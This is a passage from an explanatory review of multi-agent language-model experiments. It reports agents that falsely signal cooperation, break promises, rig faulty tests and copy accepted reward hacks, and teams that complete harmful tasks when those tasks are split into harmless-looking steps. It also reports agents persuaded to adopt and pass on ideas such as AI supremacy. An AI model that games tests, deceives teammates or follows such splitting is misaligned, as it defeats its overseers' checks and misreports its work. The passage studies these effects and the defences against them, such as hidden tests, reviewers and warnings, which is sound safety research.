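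In one version, each of the four agents heard all the others. In the ring, each agent heard only its two neighbours. In the star, the hub heard everyone and the other three heard only the hub. El Mir and colleagues ran each version 20 times with prompts that described these limits and 20 times without that description.

| Message graph | All four hunt stag, limits described | All four hunt stag, limits not described | Individual stag choices, described | Individual stag choices, not described |
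|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% | 24% | 88% |

The agents in the ring missed the same messages in both versions, so missing them cannot by itself explain why cooperation collapsed. El Mir and colleagues suggest that knowing about hidden messages made agents worry about what the unseen players intended. This is plausible in a stag hunt, because hunting stag yields more on average only if there is at least a 30 percent chance that all three other agents do the same. In the star, an outer agent that is sure the hub will hunt stag, but gives each of the two unseen agents a 50 percent chance of doing so, puts the chance that all three will at 25 percent and should hunt hare.

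But the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. The prompts that didn't mention the limits also omitted the number of players and the past actions of anyone the agent could not hear. The prompts that described the limits included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make a model more cautious.

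The complete network gives some idea of how much stating the number of players mattered, because no messages were hidden there. All four agents hunted stag 77 percent of the time when the prompt gave the number but said nothing about who could hear whom, and 100 percent of the time when the number was removed. This 23-point difference is much smaller than the gaps in the ring and the star, so stating the number probably explains only part of those gaps. The experiment can't show how much of the rest came from the description of the limits, the leading question or the hidden history.

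The effect also depended heavily on the model. In the ring with the limits described, Llama hunted stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, but DeepSeek did so only 8 percent of the time and Mixtral 7 percent. Since a single hare hunter makes the hunt fail, DeepSeek and Mixtral alone kept group cooperation near zero. The ring results might have been quite different for a team of only Llama and Qwen.

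Hiding the topology from the agents would be risky outside this game, even if it may seem best here. In this game nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, since a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that take every message at face value may be easy to exploit. Agents that can read their own system's code or documentation may also discover the topology.

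### A false signaller at the hub or at the edge

El Mir and colleagues also planted an agent that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. This made group success impossible, so they measured how often the other three agents still hunted stag. In the complete network, those agents hunted stag 98 percent of the time in the first round and 43 percent in the second.

Some models gave up on cooperation for good after the first betrayal, and others kept trying. With four players, Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always gave up, while Qwen and Llama usually persisted. The models that gave up earned more points per round (2.42, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted) because a stag hunter could never succeed with the planted agent in the group. GPT-4o gave up in all 27 of its four-player trials but in only 10 of 27 trials with five or six players, where the groups also included different models.

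In the star network, the other agents hunted stag 13 percent of the time when the false signaller was at the hub and 28 percent of the time when it was at the edge. El Mir and colleagues conclude that a false signaller does more damage at the hub, because the outer agents cannot check its message against anyone else's.

The differences may simply reflect which agents are included in each average. When the false signaller is the hub, the three remaining agents are all outer agents. When it is at the edge, they include the hub, which hears everyone and so has less reason to be cautious. Suppose outer agents hunt stag 13.3 percent of the time and hubs 55 percent, whether or not anyone is lying. The average would then be 13 percent with a false hub, 27 percent with a false signaller at the edge and 24 percent with no false signaller, close to the reported 13, 28 and 24 percent. So the false signaller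 may have made no difference in the star, where cooperation had already collapsed. Comparing only the outer agents across the three conditions would settle this.

The 20 trials are also less informative than 20 independent groups would be, because they used the same four models, all at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. The hub and the false signaller did vary between trials, however. The main pattern held when El Mir and colleagues swapped in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the ring without a description of the limits, group cooperation was between 96 and 100 percent for every set of models.

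### Private messages and public broadcasts

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared games with and without messages. All agents ran on Gemma-3-12B and were instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. In every round, an agent's choice had a 10 percent chance of being reversed by accident, so a partner could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

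In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents recover from these accidents. Without messages, two neutral agents could each punish the other just as the other returned to cooperation. With messages, an agent could announce that it wanted to cooperate again. The chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9 to 22 percent. Deceptive agents used messages too, but they broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, and their partners could respond by defecting. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to model which types of agent would become more or less common over time, deceptive agents survived in some cases without messages but died out with them.

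A four-player game gave the opposite result. In each round, agents chose between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise destroy the harvest. Pollution rose by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so an average of two agents had to clean each round to offset it. Every agent received every other agent's messages.

| One deceptive agent with three benevolent agents (apples per round) | No messages | Messages |
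|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. The honest agents cleaned more often than they did without messages. They could not stop a free rider from harvesting, and if they stopped cleaning, they would hurt one another as well as the free rider. In the two-player game, by contrast, defecting against a deceiver hurt nobody else.

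The two games differed in their payoffs and number of players as well as in who heard the messages, and no condition combined the four-player game with private messages, so this comparison doesn't show that private messages are safer than broadcasts. The interaction graph is the more likely reason for the different results, because agents could withhold cooperation from a deceiver in only one of the games. Private channels also have risks, such as price-fixing.

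Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. In the four-player game, communication also made the exploitation harder to notice from the group's results, because total output rose by 11 percent when agents could talk, even though each honest agent's share fell by about a third.

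## Experiments on cheating and goals that pass between working agents

In the games described so far, defection was one of the available moves. An agent doing shared work can also defect by breaking a rule in its instructions, for example by rigging a test instead of solving the problem. Experiments from 2026 show that language-model agents pick up this kind of cheating from one another's work. The pattern of links between agents affects how far the cheating spreads, but three other factors had larger effects in these experiments: the choice of model, whether honest work could succeed, and whether the system had marked the cheat as accepted.

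### A test that honest agents cannot pass

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct solution, or abort and report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer.

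Each agent worked on a private copy of the problem, so a cheat didn't directly harm its teammates. The agents were linked only through a shared record, a file containing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most versions, the record labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, only cheats could be labelled "accepted".

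In live teams of 4 and 16 agents, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison wasn't randomised, because what an agent saw depended on the actions of its teammates, which were copies of the same model working on the same problem. If a problem is easy to cheat on, an agent is more likely to see a cheat and also more likely to cheat without having seen one.

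The live teams began cheating without a planted agent. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. If each agent had cheated independently at that rate, a team of four would have had at least one cheat to copy 80 percent of the time, and a team of 16 almost always.

To test whether seeing the cheat caused the copying, Vaid planted the code of a real cheater in the record and changed one feature at a time, usually with 84 fresh agents per version. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Fewer agents copied an accepted cheat if the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. These differences are good evidence of cause and effect because the agents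 were otherwise identical and worked on the same problems.

The effect also persisted once the cheat was no longer in the record. Some agents solved a first problem with a record that showed an accepted cheat, and others solved it with an empty record. All of them then solved a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. An operator who deletes a cheat from the shared file may therefore also need to reset the agents that have read it.

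### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Vaid then ran 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the submissions of its six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater. The clustered networks were triangular lattices with opposite edges joined, and the others had random links.

The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The gap mentioned earlier between random networks (34 percent) and clustered ones (26 percent) is in the direction a simple contagion would produce, but it comes from only 12 networks.

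The cheating cannot all have spread from the planted cheater. In a lattice of this kind, only 60 agents, or 24 percent of the others, are within four steps of any given agent, yet cheating in the clustered networks passed that level in four rounds. Vaid also reports that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. These extra starting points probably narrowed the gap between the layouts, because a lattice's long paths slow a simple contagion less when it starts in several places at once. The gap might be much larger with a model that never cheats unprompted.

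The table separates the comparisons that Vaid controlled from those that arose as the agents worked.

| Comparison | Assigned by the experimenter? | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Live teams: saw an accepted cheat, or only honest work | No | 94% and 4% |
| Planted cheat labelled accepted, or rejected | Yes | Nearly all, and most |
| New problem after seeing an accepted cheat, or an empty record | Yes | 70% and 32% |
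| Networks with random links, or clustered links | Yes | 34% and 26% |
| Networks: had a cheating neighbour, or none | No | 44% and 2% |

The comparison between neighbours could exaggerate the effect of exposure. Cheating neighbours became more common in later rounds, when agents may have been more willing to cheat anyway, perhaps because they kept seeing honest work fail. The planted records make it likely that exposure explains much of the gap, but they don't show how much.

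The agents in these networks did not cheat on a second problem, so the figures above are not general rates for coding work. The same layout with the same number of agents can give a very different result on a different task.

### When honest work can also pass

Honest agents in Vaid's task never produced an accepted solution for others to imitate, though in most real projects they would. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied problems that agents could solve honestly at least some of the time. Their sources were two small open-weight models that had learned through reinforcement learning to tamper with the test program instead of solving the problem. Fourteen other models without this training received the sources' passing code from other problems as examples, then wrote their own. A second, stricter evaluation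 identified reward hacks, submissions that passed only by tampering.

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent's passing code became the next agent's examples, so only the first agent saw the source's work. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks as the chain went on. On problems that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one type of hack became more common after the source had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

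A formula from Hu and colleagues explains why difficulty matters so much. Suppose each agent sees k examples, and a small share x of all passing code is hacked. About kx of the agents then see one hacked example. Let θ be the chance that such an agent writes a working hack, and u the chance that an agent with only clean examples solves the problem. Hacks then appear at a rate of kxθ per attempt and honest solutions at a rate of about u, so the hacked share of passing code in the next step is roughly

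(kθ/u) × x

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, for example, if agents solve 80 percent of problems, kθ/u is 0.63 and the hacked share falls by over a third at each step. If they solve 30 percent, kθ/u is 1.67 and the share grows by two thirds, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat. The factor kθ/u works like the reproduction number in disease models. In Vaid's task, no honest solution could pass the visible tests, so u was effectively zero and there were no honest solutions to dilute the hacked ones.

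The formula assumes that agents hack only after seeing a hack, but Vaid's first-round results contradict this for at least one model. It also treats θ as fixed, but an agent may be less likely to copy one hack among ten examples than one among three, so doubling the number of examples may not double the spread.

The same pattern appeared when a clean agent combined the work of one source and three clean coders into a final submission. The submission was almost never a hack if at least one clean coder had passed the tests, and hacks survived most often when none had. An operator could therefore concentrate checks on the tasks that agents usually fail.

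### Models differ more than layouts do

Hu and colleagues found very large differences between models. The table gives results for the source whose hack spread more easily. That hack took the form of an ordinary-looking configuration file. The last column covers only cases where the agent's first submission failed and it tried again after seeing the error messages.

| Model | Hacked at first attempt, 3 examples | Hacked at first attempt, 10 examples | Hacked after failing, 10 examples |
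|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Vaid's results appear to show the reverse. Most of those experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which readily copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one. It reported the faulty test every time it could see an accepted cheat, so its low rate of cheating can't be due to difficulty understanding or writing the cheat.

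Differences in model version and the effect of failure may explain part of the disagreement. Claude Opus 5 copied far fewer hacks on the first attempt than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than both. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but it hacked in a quarter of cases after that attempt failed. Vaid's task resembles the situation after a failure, because every honest attempt failed a test. However, Claude Opus 5 hacked more often than GPT-5.5 even after failing, so failure alone doesn't reverse the order. A team that measured only first attempts would have badly underestimated the risk from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

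A model may also copy few hacks because it lacks the skill. Most of the open-weight models in Hu and colleagues' experiment hardly copied the hacks, and some of them may have been unable to. Such a model could copy and pass on more hacks as its coding improves.

A model that resists one kind of influence may still be susceptible to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant to these ideas, but it was among the models most likely to copy hacked code. GPT-5.4 rejected the idea of AI supremacy when a teammate promoted it in a coding project. In pairwise conversations, however, it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas that called for a particular action. Perhaps models recognise an attempt at persuasion more easily than a bad example in code they have reason to reuse.

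### Warnings and reviewers

In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced copying when the record had no labels. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, warnings largely failed. Placement also mattered, since a note in the record from an honest agent that had aborted did not reduce cheating.

Agents may treat acceptance as evidence of what the operator really wants, since the system has approved the cheat even though the written rules forbid it and a teammate objects. Vaid suggests withholding the "accepted" label until code has passed hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to have an acceptance reversed.

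Rejecting cheats has limited benefit because a rejected cheat can remain visible. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. In the live teams, 33 percent cheated with an empty record, so seeing the rejected cheat may have had little effect. This comparison is loose because the two experiments had different rules for acceptance. Vaid lists removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research.

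Reviewers are open to the same influence. Hu and colleagues had a separate agent accept or reject each submission before delivery. These reviewers blocked most hacks, but most of them let more through when they could see that the submission had passed the default tests. A reviewer that judges the code without seeing those results should be harder to fool. Even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Asking coders to check their own work reduced hacks for every model tested, though most models still produced some.

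Papadopoulos and colleagues put a warning about self-spreading ideas in agents' system prompts, and it gave the strongest protection in any of these experiments. Warned agents stayed nearly immune even when the experimenters developed new messages specifically to overcome the warning. Some also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to abandon the idea.

That result comes from conversations between pairs of agents, not from a working team. It is unclear whether a similar warning would stop agents from copying accepted cheats. Vaid's agents already had instructions against the exact behaviour they copied. But those instructions only named a forbidden act, and agents may need to be told what kind of influence to expect, as the warning did, before they discount what they see their teammates do.

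### Bottlenecks and distance

Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared two layouts of a six-agent coding team. One agent had instructions to promote an idea, which was benign in some runs (a love of whales) and harmful in others (AI supremacy). This agent could message all five teammates in the fully connected layout, but in the other it could message only one, which could message the remaining four. The experimenters counted an agent as converted only if its private notes clearly advocated the idea at the end.

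Far fewer agents adopted the ideas in the second layout, mainly because the ideas failed to pass from the middle agent to the others. Some decline is to be expected from arithmetic alone. Suppose each exposure to a converted agent has a 50 percent chance of success. With full connection, half of the five teammates adopt the idea directly. With the bottleneck, the middle agent adopts it half the time and each of the other four a quarter of the time, for an average of 30 percent. (This ignores any later influence among the teammates.)

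Part of the measured drop may be specific to the experiment. The experimenters had selected the messages for their success in the fully connected layout, and messages selected for spreading over two steps might have crossed the bottleneck more often. In some runs the idea got through anyway. All the clean agents also shared a set of files, so the layout restricted only how the idea entered the team, and the middle agent could then reach everyone.

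How well a bottleneck protects a team therefore depends on the agent in the middle. If that agent has a 10 percent chance of adopting the idea instead of 50 percent, the team's average chance falls from 30 to 6 percent, even if the other four are as susceptible as before. An operator with one especially resistant model would benefit most from placing it in the middle. The bottleneck gives no protection if the idea starts with the middle agent or beyond it.

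In longer chains of pairwise conversations, agents often reworded an idea until most of its original content was gone, yet it kept spreading at about the same rate. Counting the agents that pass an idea on may therefore overstate how many would act on the original goal. A specific way of rigging a test may change less as it spreads, because a later agent can copy working code without restating it.

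A bias that no message mentions can also survive several steps, though it weakens. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents in a chain a hidden bias towards a particular animal. The agents passed messages down the chain, and the experimenters discarded the few conversations that named the animal. The table shows how much more often each agent chose "lion" than it did after similar conversations with no deliberate bias.

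| Position in the chain | Average increase for "lion" |
|---|---|
| First agent (biased by the experimenters) | 20.2 times |
| Second | 6.3 times |
| Third | 5.0 times |
| Fourth | 3.3 times |
| Fifth | 2.0 times |
| Sixth | 2.1 times |

Lions were one of the clearer cases. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a significant increase at the sixth agent. Weckbecker and colleagues found no significant difference between a one-way chain and one where replies went back to the first agent.

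The effect on a more consequential trait, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, was small. In a chain of three agents, the experimenters compared biases chosen to make the first agent more accurate with biases chosen to make it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy between the two conditions was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. By comparison, openly instructing the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. The experiments used small models, mainly one with seven billion parameters.

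If influence fades with each step, layouts with short paths, such as a star, should preserve more of it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect hub layouts to be especially vulnerable for this reason, but they did not test one.

Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about agents in hub-like positions. They used the same two sources as planners that wrote instructions for clean coders. Some coders produced hacks even though the planner showed them no hacked code. When the more influential source was the planner and both agents could revise after each failure, 2 to 19 percent of problems led to a hack if the coder was a leading closed model, and up to 41 percent if it was an open-weight model. With a clean planner, at most 1 percent of problems did. A planner that serves many coders could therefore spread a hack to all of them, even if they never see one another's work.

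Orchestrators can also increase a cheating coder's influence without cheating themselves. When assigning each task to one of four coders, several orchestrators picked the hacking coder more often than they picked an honest version of the same model in its place. They could see each coder's record of passing the tests, and hacking improves that record. If the coders share their work, the hacker's extra assignments give the others more hacks to copy.

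### Majorities and group size

An agent may also copy a behaviour simply because most others have adopted it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of every other agent's position on a question and chose one of two sides. It saw no arguments and had no memory of its earlier choices. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats versus dogs.

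A single formula described almost all the results. If m is the share of the group on side A minus the share on side B, an agent chooses A with probability

½[1 + tanh(s(m + h))]

Here s is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own lean towards A. Suppose s = 2 and h = 0.2. When the group is evenly divided, the agent chooses A 69 percent of the time. When everyone else is on side B, it chooses A only 4 percent of the time. A large group that starts on side B will therefore tend to stay there, with about 94 percent of agents on the side they individually lean against. If h is above roughly 0.27, the lean is strong enough to move the group to A.

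For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60 percent for a Gemini model and about 30 percent for a ChatGPT model. Within the same family, larger models tended to conform more. Prompt wording shifted the exact boundary but did not remove the effect.

De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed sides. On one question, 35 of them moved a group of 50 to the side it had originally leaned against, and the group stayed there after the 35 left. On another question, even 225 could not change the group permanently. For some opinion pairs, the model predicts that adding less than 10 percent of the group's size would be enough. Removing the agents that started a behaviour may therefore fail to end it, as in the threshold models of close-knit teams.

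These were opinions, with no task to complete and no rule to break. "Misaligned" here means only that the group ended up on the side it did not lean towards when evenly divided. An agent deciding whether to rig a test has information besides a headcount, and some models plainly ignore the headcount, as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

The effect of group size depends on the group's starting state. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a coordination game in which agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. Both earned points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The experimenters extracted the models' choice probabilities and used them to simulate groups of up to tens of thousands of agents.

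In small groups either word could win. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. In one example with GPT-4o, that word's share of wins rose from 63 percent in the smallest group shown to 100 percent in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word sometimes differed from the one agents initially preferred. With one pair, a single Llama agent favoured the first word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second.

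Chance helps explain why small groups are less predictable. If 16 agents choose at random, a split of 10 to 6 is typical, which gives the next agent a large majority to follow. With 256 agents, a typical split is about 136 to 120, so the models' shared tendencies have more influence than luck. But once a large group has moved to the wrong side, chance decisions are unlikely to bring it back. De Marzo and colleagues also found that agents' own leanings tended to weaken as the list of other agents grew from 20 to 500, while conformity stayed the same or became slightly stronger.

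A trial with a few agents can therefore be misleading about a much larger deployment. It may produce a bad outcome mostly by luck, or fail to produce one that a larger group would reach every time. Repeating the trial many times would reveal the first problem but not the second. Detecting the second requires tests at several group sizes and from several starting points, including one in which most agents already behave badly.

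## Tests of small agent teams with a faulty or hostile member

A designer who can't rule out a bad agent may still be able to limit its damage by choosing the team's layout. Research on this goes back at least to NetSafe (Yu et al., 2024), which studied how well linked language-model agents resist misinformation and harmful content. Four studies from 2026 have since compared layouts. The two that varied the bad agent's position both found that it had more influence at the centre of a star than at the edge. The four studies often disagree on other points, including whether a ring contains errors or spreads them.

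### The centre and the edge of a star

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of human opinion in which an agent's next belief depends on its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs, while the bad agent's belief never changes.

Take a star of six agents. Five are honest and start out sure of the right answer, and the sixth always gives the same wrong one. With illustrative weights, an honest agent's confidence in the wrong answer after each round is

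0.25 × its initial confidence + 0.375 × its current confidence + 0.375 × its neighbours' average confidence

If the bad agent is at the centre, the five honest agents hear only from it. Their confidence in the wrong answer rises from zero to 38 percent after one round and 52 percent after two, then levels off at 60 percent. If there are only two possible answers, all five switch to the wrong one in the second round.

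If the bad agent is at the edge, the honest hub hears it alongside four honest agents. Once beliefs settle, an honest agent's confidence in the wrong answer is 0.6 times its neighbours' average. If the hub's confidence is h, each honest outer agent's is therefore 0.6h, and

h = 0.6 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6h)

This gives h ≈ 0.17 and puts the honest outer agents at about 0.10, so no agent switches. In a complete network with the same weights, honest agents settle at 23 percent.

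Adding honest agents helps only if they can communicate with one another. With 21 agents instead of six, the figure for the complete network falls from 23 to 7 percent, but it still reaches 60 percent for agents around a bad hub. Abedini and colleagues show that if agents have no lasting attachment to their initial beliefs, a single stubborn agent eventually converts everyone connected to it, wherever it sits. The layout then affects only how long this takes.

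Experiments tested these predictions on teams of six agents, one of them bad, that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no bad agent was present, and measured how often honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Averaged over six models, this happened 65 percent of the time with the bad agent at the centre of a star, 24 percent with it at the edge of the star, and 33 percent in a complete network. Larger teams, of up to eight agents, were generally more resistant, but least so when the bad agent was at the centre.

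The opinion model also fitted the agents' stated beliefs, accounting for 85 to 98 percent of the variation. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the first rounds and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. Those last rounds were fairly easy to predict, though, because beliefs had usually settled by then.

An operator can also tell agents whom to trust. In one test, the operator scored each agent on ten trial questions and attached the scores to its later messages. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the switching rate from 19 to 2 percent. But when the bad agent behaved well during the trial, the rate rose to 83 percent, because the honest agents now had a reason to believe it. Updating the scores after the trial brought the rate down to 35 percent, still above the 19 percent seen without scores.

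### Chains, rings and complete networks

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared five communication layouts for a team of five agents. The agents, all running on the same model, made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. For one round, the experimenters replaced one or more agents' answers with biased ones based only on the person's sex. The affected agents then answered normally again. The table shows how many later decisions changed for Qwen3-8B, the model most inclined to adopt the bias.

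| Layout | Where the biased answer entered | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | 25% at the second agent |
| Chain | Second agent | 32% at the third agent |
| Star | Centre | 27% at the outer agents, 22% at the centre itself |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Almost none at the centre |
| Star | All four outer agents | About 13.5% at the centre |
| Mesh (each agent hears three others) | Four of the five agents | About 10% across the team |
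| Complete | Four of the five agents | About 12% across the team |

An agent in a chain receives only the previous agent's answer, which may be biased. In a complete network, an agent that receives one biased answer also receives three unbiased ones.

In a chain, a biased answer generally changed more decisions the closer to the end it entered. With the larger Gemma model, it changed 17 percent of decisions when it entered at the first agent and 30 percent when it entered at the fourth. Chataigner and colleagues also tested a cycle, in which the last agent's answer goes back to the first agent for a final decision. With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer changed that decision less often than it changed the last agent's decision in the chain, wherever it entered. An agent that has already judged the case for itself may be harder to sway, so it could be a good choice to make the final decision.

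By contrast, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) found that the ring was the safest layout. Six agents running on three models answered factual questions over five rounds, under attacks that introduced false claims.

| Layout | Accuracy | False claims | Average cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Complete | 80.8% | 12.6% | 4.8 |
| Scale-free | 79.5% | 13.9% | 5.6 |

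The two rings work differently. In Chataigner and colleagues' cycle, agents take turns, and each answer goes to one agent that has heard nothing else. In Jamshidi's ring, all six agents answer in every round, and a false claim gets around the ring only if several agents in turn pass it on.

The scale-free result is harder to interpret. Six agents are too few for a real scale-free network, so this one is probably closer to a star with some extra links. Jamshidi reports a reproduction number above 1 for it, but the formula behind that number assumes that structurally influential agents have more influence. The share of false claims is better evidence, and it differed by less than five percentage points across the layouts. Accuracy differed more between models (78.1 percent for GPT-5.3 and 91.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so the results could depend on which model occupied the hub.

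The share of false claims also depended on which component was faulty. It was 12.8 percent with one compromised agent and between 14.5 and 16.4 percent, depending on which of the paper's tables is used, when the component that checked claims was corrupted. With two compromised agents, the share was just under 10 percent, but they also introduced fewer false claims than one did.

### Harmful requests from outside the team

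*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied honest teams that received harmful requests from a user. The results are still relevant to teams with a bad member, because a bad orchestrator would also pass harmful work to honest agents. Each team had four specialists, and the star team also had an orchestrator. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

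| Setting | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (100 tasks) | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code (160 tasks) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop computer (44 tasks) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest layout for browser tasks and the least risky team layout for code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much of the task each agent can see. Specialists in the star received small steps that looked harmless on their own, while every agent in the mesh could see the full goal and refuse it. In the coding chain, later agents may have mistaken a harmful request for an ordinary specification because it reached them through the usual stages of design, coding, review and testing. If this explanation is right, telling the workers in a star what their steps are for could make the star safer without changing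 any links. However, the browser mesh completed only 81 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 95 to 98 percent for the chain and the star.

The riskiest layout also varied by model, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the browser, Qwen3-VL completed 37 percent of harmful tasks in the star and about 20 percent in the chain and the mesh. Llama 70B completed the most in the mesh, at 36 percent, but only one fewer task in the star. The overall level of risk differed much more clearly between models. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any layout, so switching to it would have protected a team better than rearranging the agents.

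### Why the rankings conflict

| Study | Source of the fault | Who takes the final decision | Safest | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | One agent, in every round | Nobody; the measure is how many agents switch | Star with the bad agent at the edge | Star with the bad agent at the centre |
| Chataigner and colleagues | One to four agents, for one round | A majority in complete and mesh networks, one agent in the others | Complete and mesh | Chain and cycle |
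| Jamshidi | Compromised agents or a corrupted checker | A weighted vote | Ring | Scale-free |
| Hagag and colleagues | A user outside the team | Nobody; the measure is harmful tasks completed | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

How a team reaches its final decision can change which design looks safer. Suppose five agents all exchange messages, one always gives the wrong answer, and each of the other four independently adopts it with probability p. If one of the honest agents decides for the team, the team is wrong with probability p. If all five decide by majority vote, the team is wrong when at least two honest agents adopt the wrong answer. At p = 0.1, voting lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 10 to 5 percent. At p = 0.3, it raises the chance from 30 to 35 percent. The two methods are equally reliable when p is about 0.23, so the better one depends on how easily the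 model is swayed. Voting also protects less if the honest agents make the same errors, as copies of one model often do.

In *Corrupting Ties*, complete networks voted and chains did not, so the decision rule changed along with the layout. The rule can't explain the whole difference between layouts, because even before any vote, individual agents changed their answers less often in complete networks than in chains. Voting added some protection. When four agents in a complete network running Qwen3-8B gave biased answers in the second round, 10 percent of later individual decisions changed, but only 5 percent of team decisions did.

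More rounds increase the effect of a persistent fault but reduce the effect of a one-off fault. In the worked example, the agents around a bad hub still preferred the right answer after one round, so a test that stopped there would have missed the problem. In Chataigner and colleagues' experiment, the biased answer appeared only once, and the affected agents in complete and mesh networks partly recovered in the next round. An experiment with a one-off error therefore probably underestimates the effect of a permanently bad agent.

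Models can also react to the same message in opposite ways. A chain made both the larger Gemma model and Qwen3-8B less stable, but only Qwen3-8B clearly followed the biased agent. Gemma changed many decisions but on balance moved away from the bias. A layout that changes more decisions therefore doesn't necessarily spread the fault further.

### How false beliefs differ from defection

These experiments are most informative about defection when their results depend on how many agents see the bad agent's messages. An agent can't copy cheating it never sees, so a bad agent at a hub should have an advantage in spreading either a wrong answer or a bad practice.

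The results for dense networks are less likely to carry over to cheating. Honest neighbours can correct a false belief because they have evidence against it, and more links bring more of that evidence. But when an agent sees a teammate's cheat succeed, it correctly learns that cheating can work, and its honest neighbours can't refute that. This may be why teammates' warnings did so little against accepted cheats in Vaid's shared-record experiments. Complete networks could therefore be among the riskier layouts for cheating, even if they are among the safer ones for false beliefs.

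The measures also leave out harm that doesn't spread. An agent that skips its tests can break code for the whole team even if no other agent imitates it. At the edge of a star network, it might convert no one and so be rated harmless in these experiments. The stag hunt with a false signaller comes closer to testing defection, because the planted agent's own move made the hunt fail.

### One agent responsible for the whole

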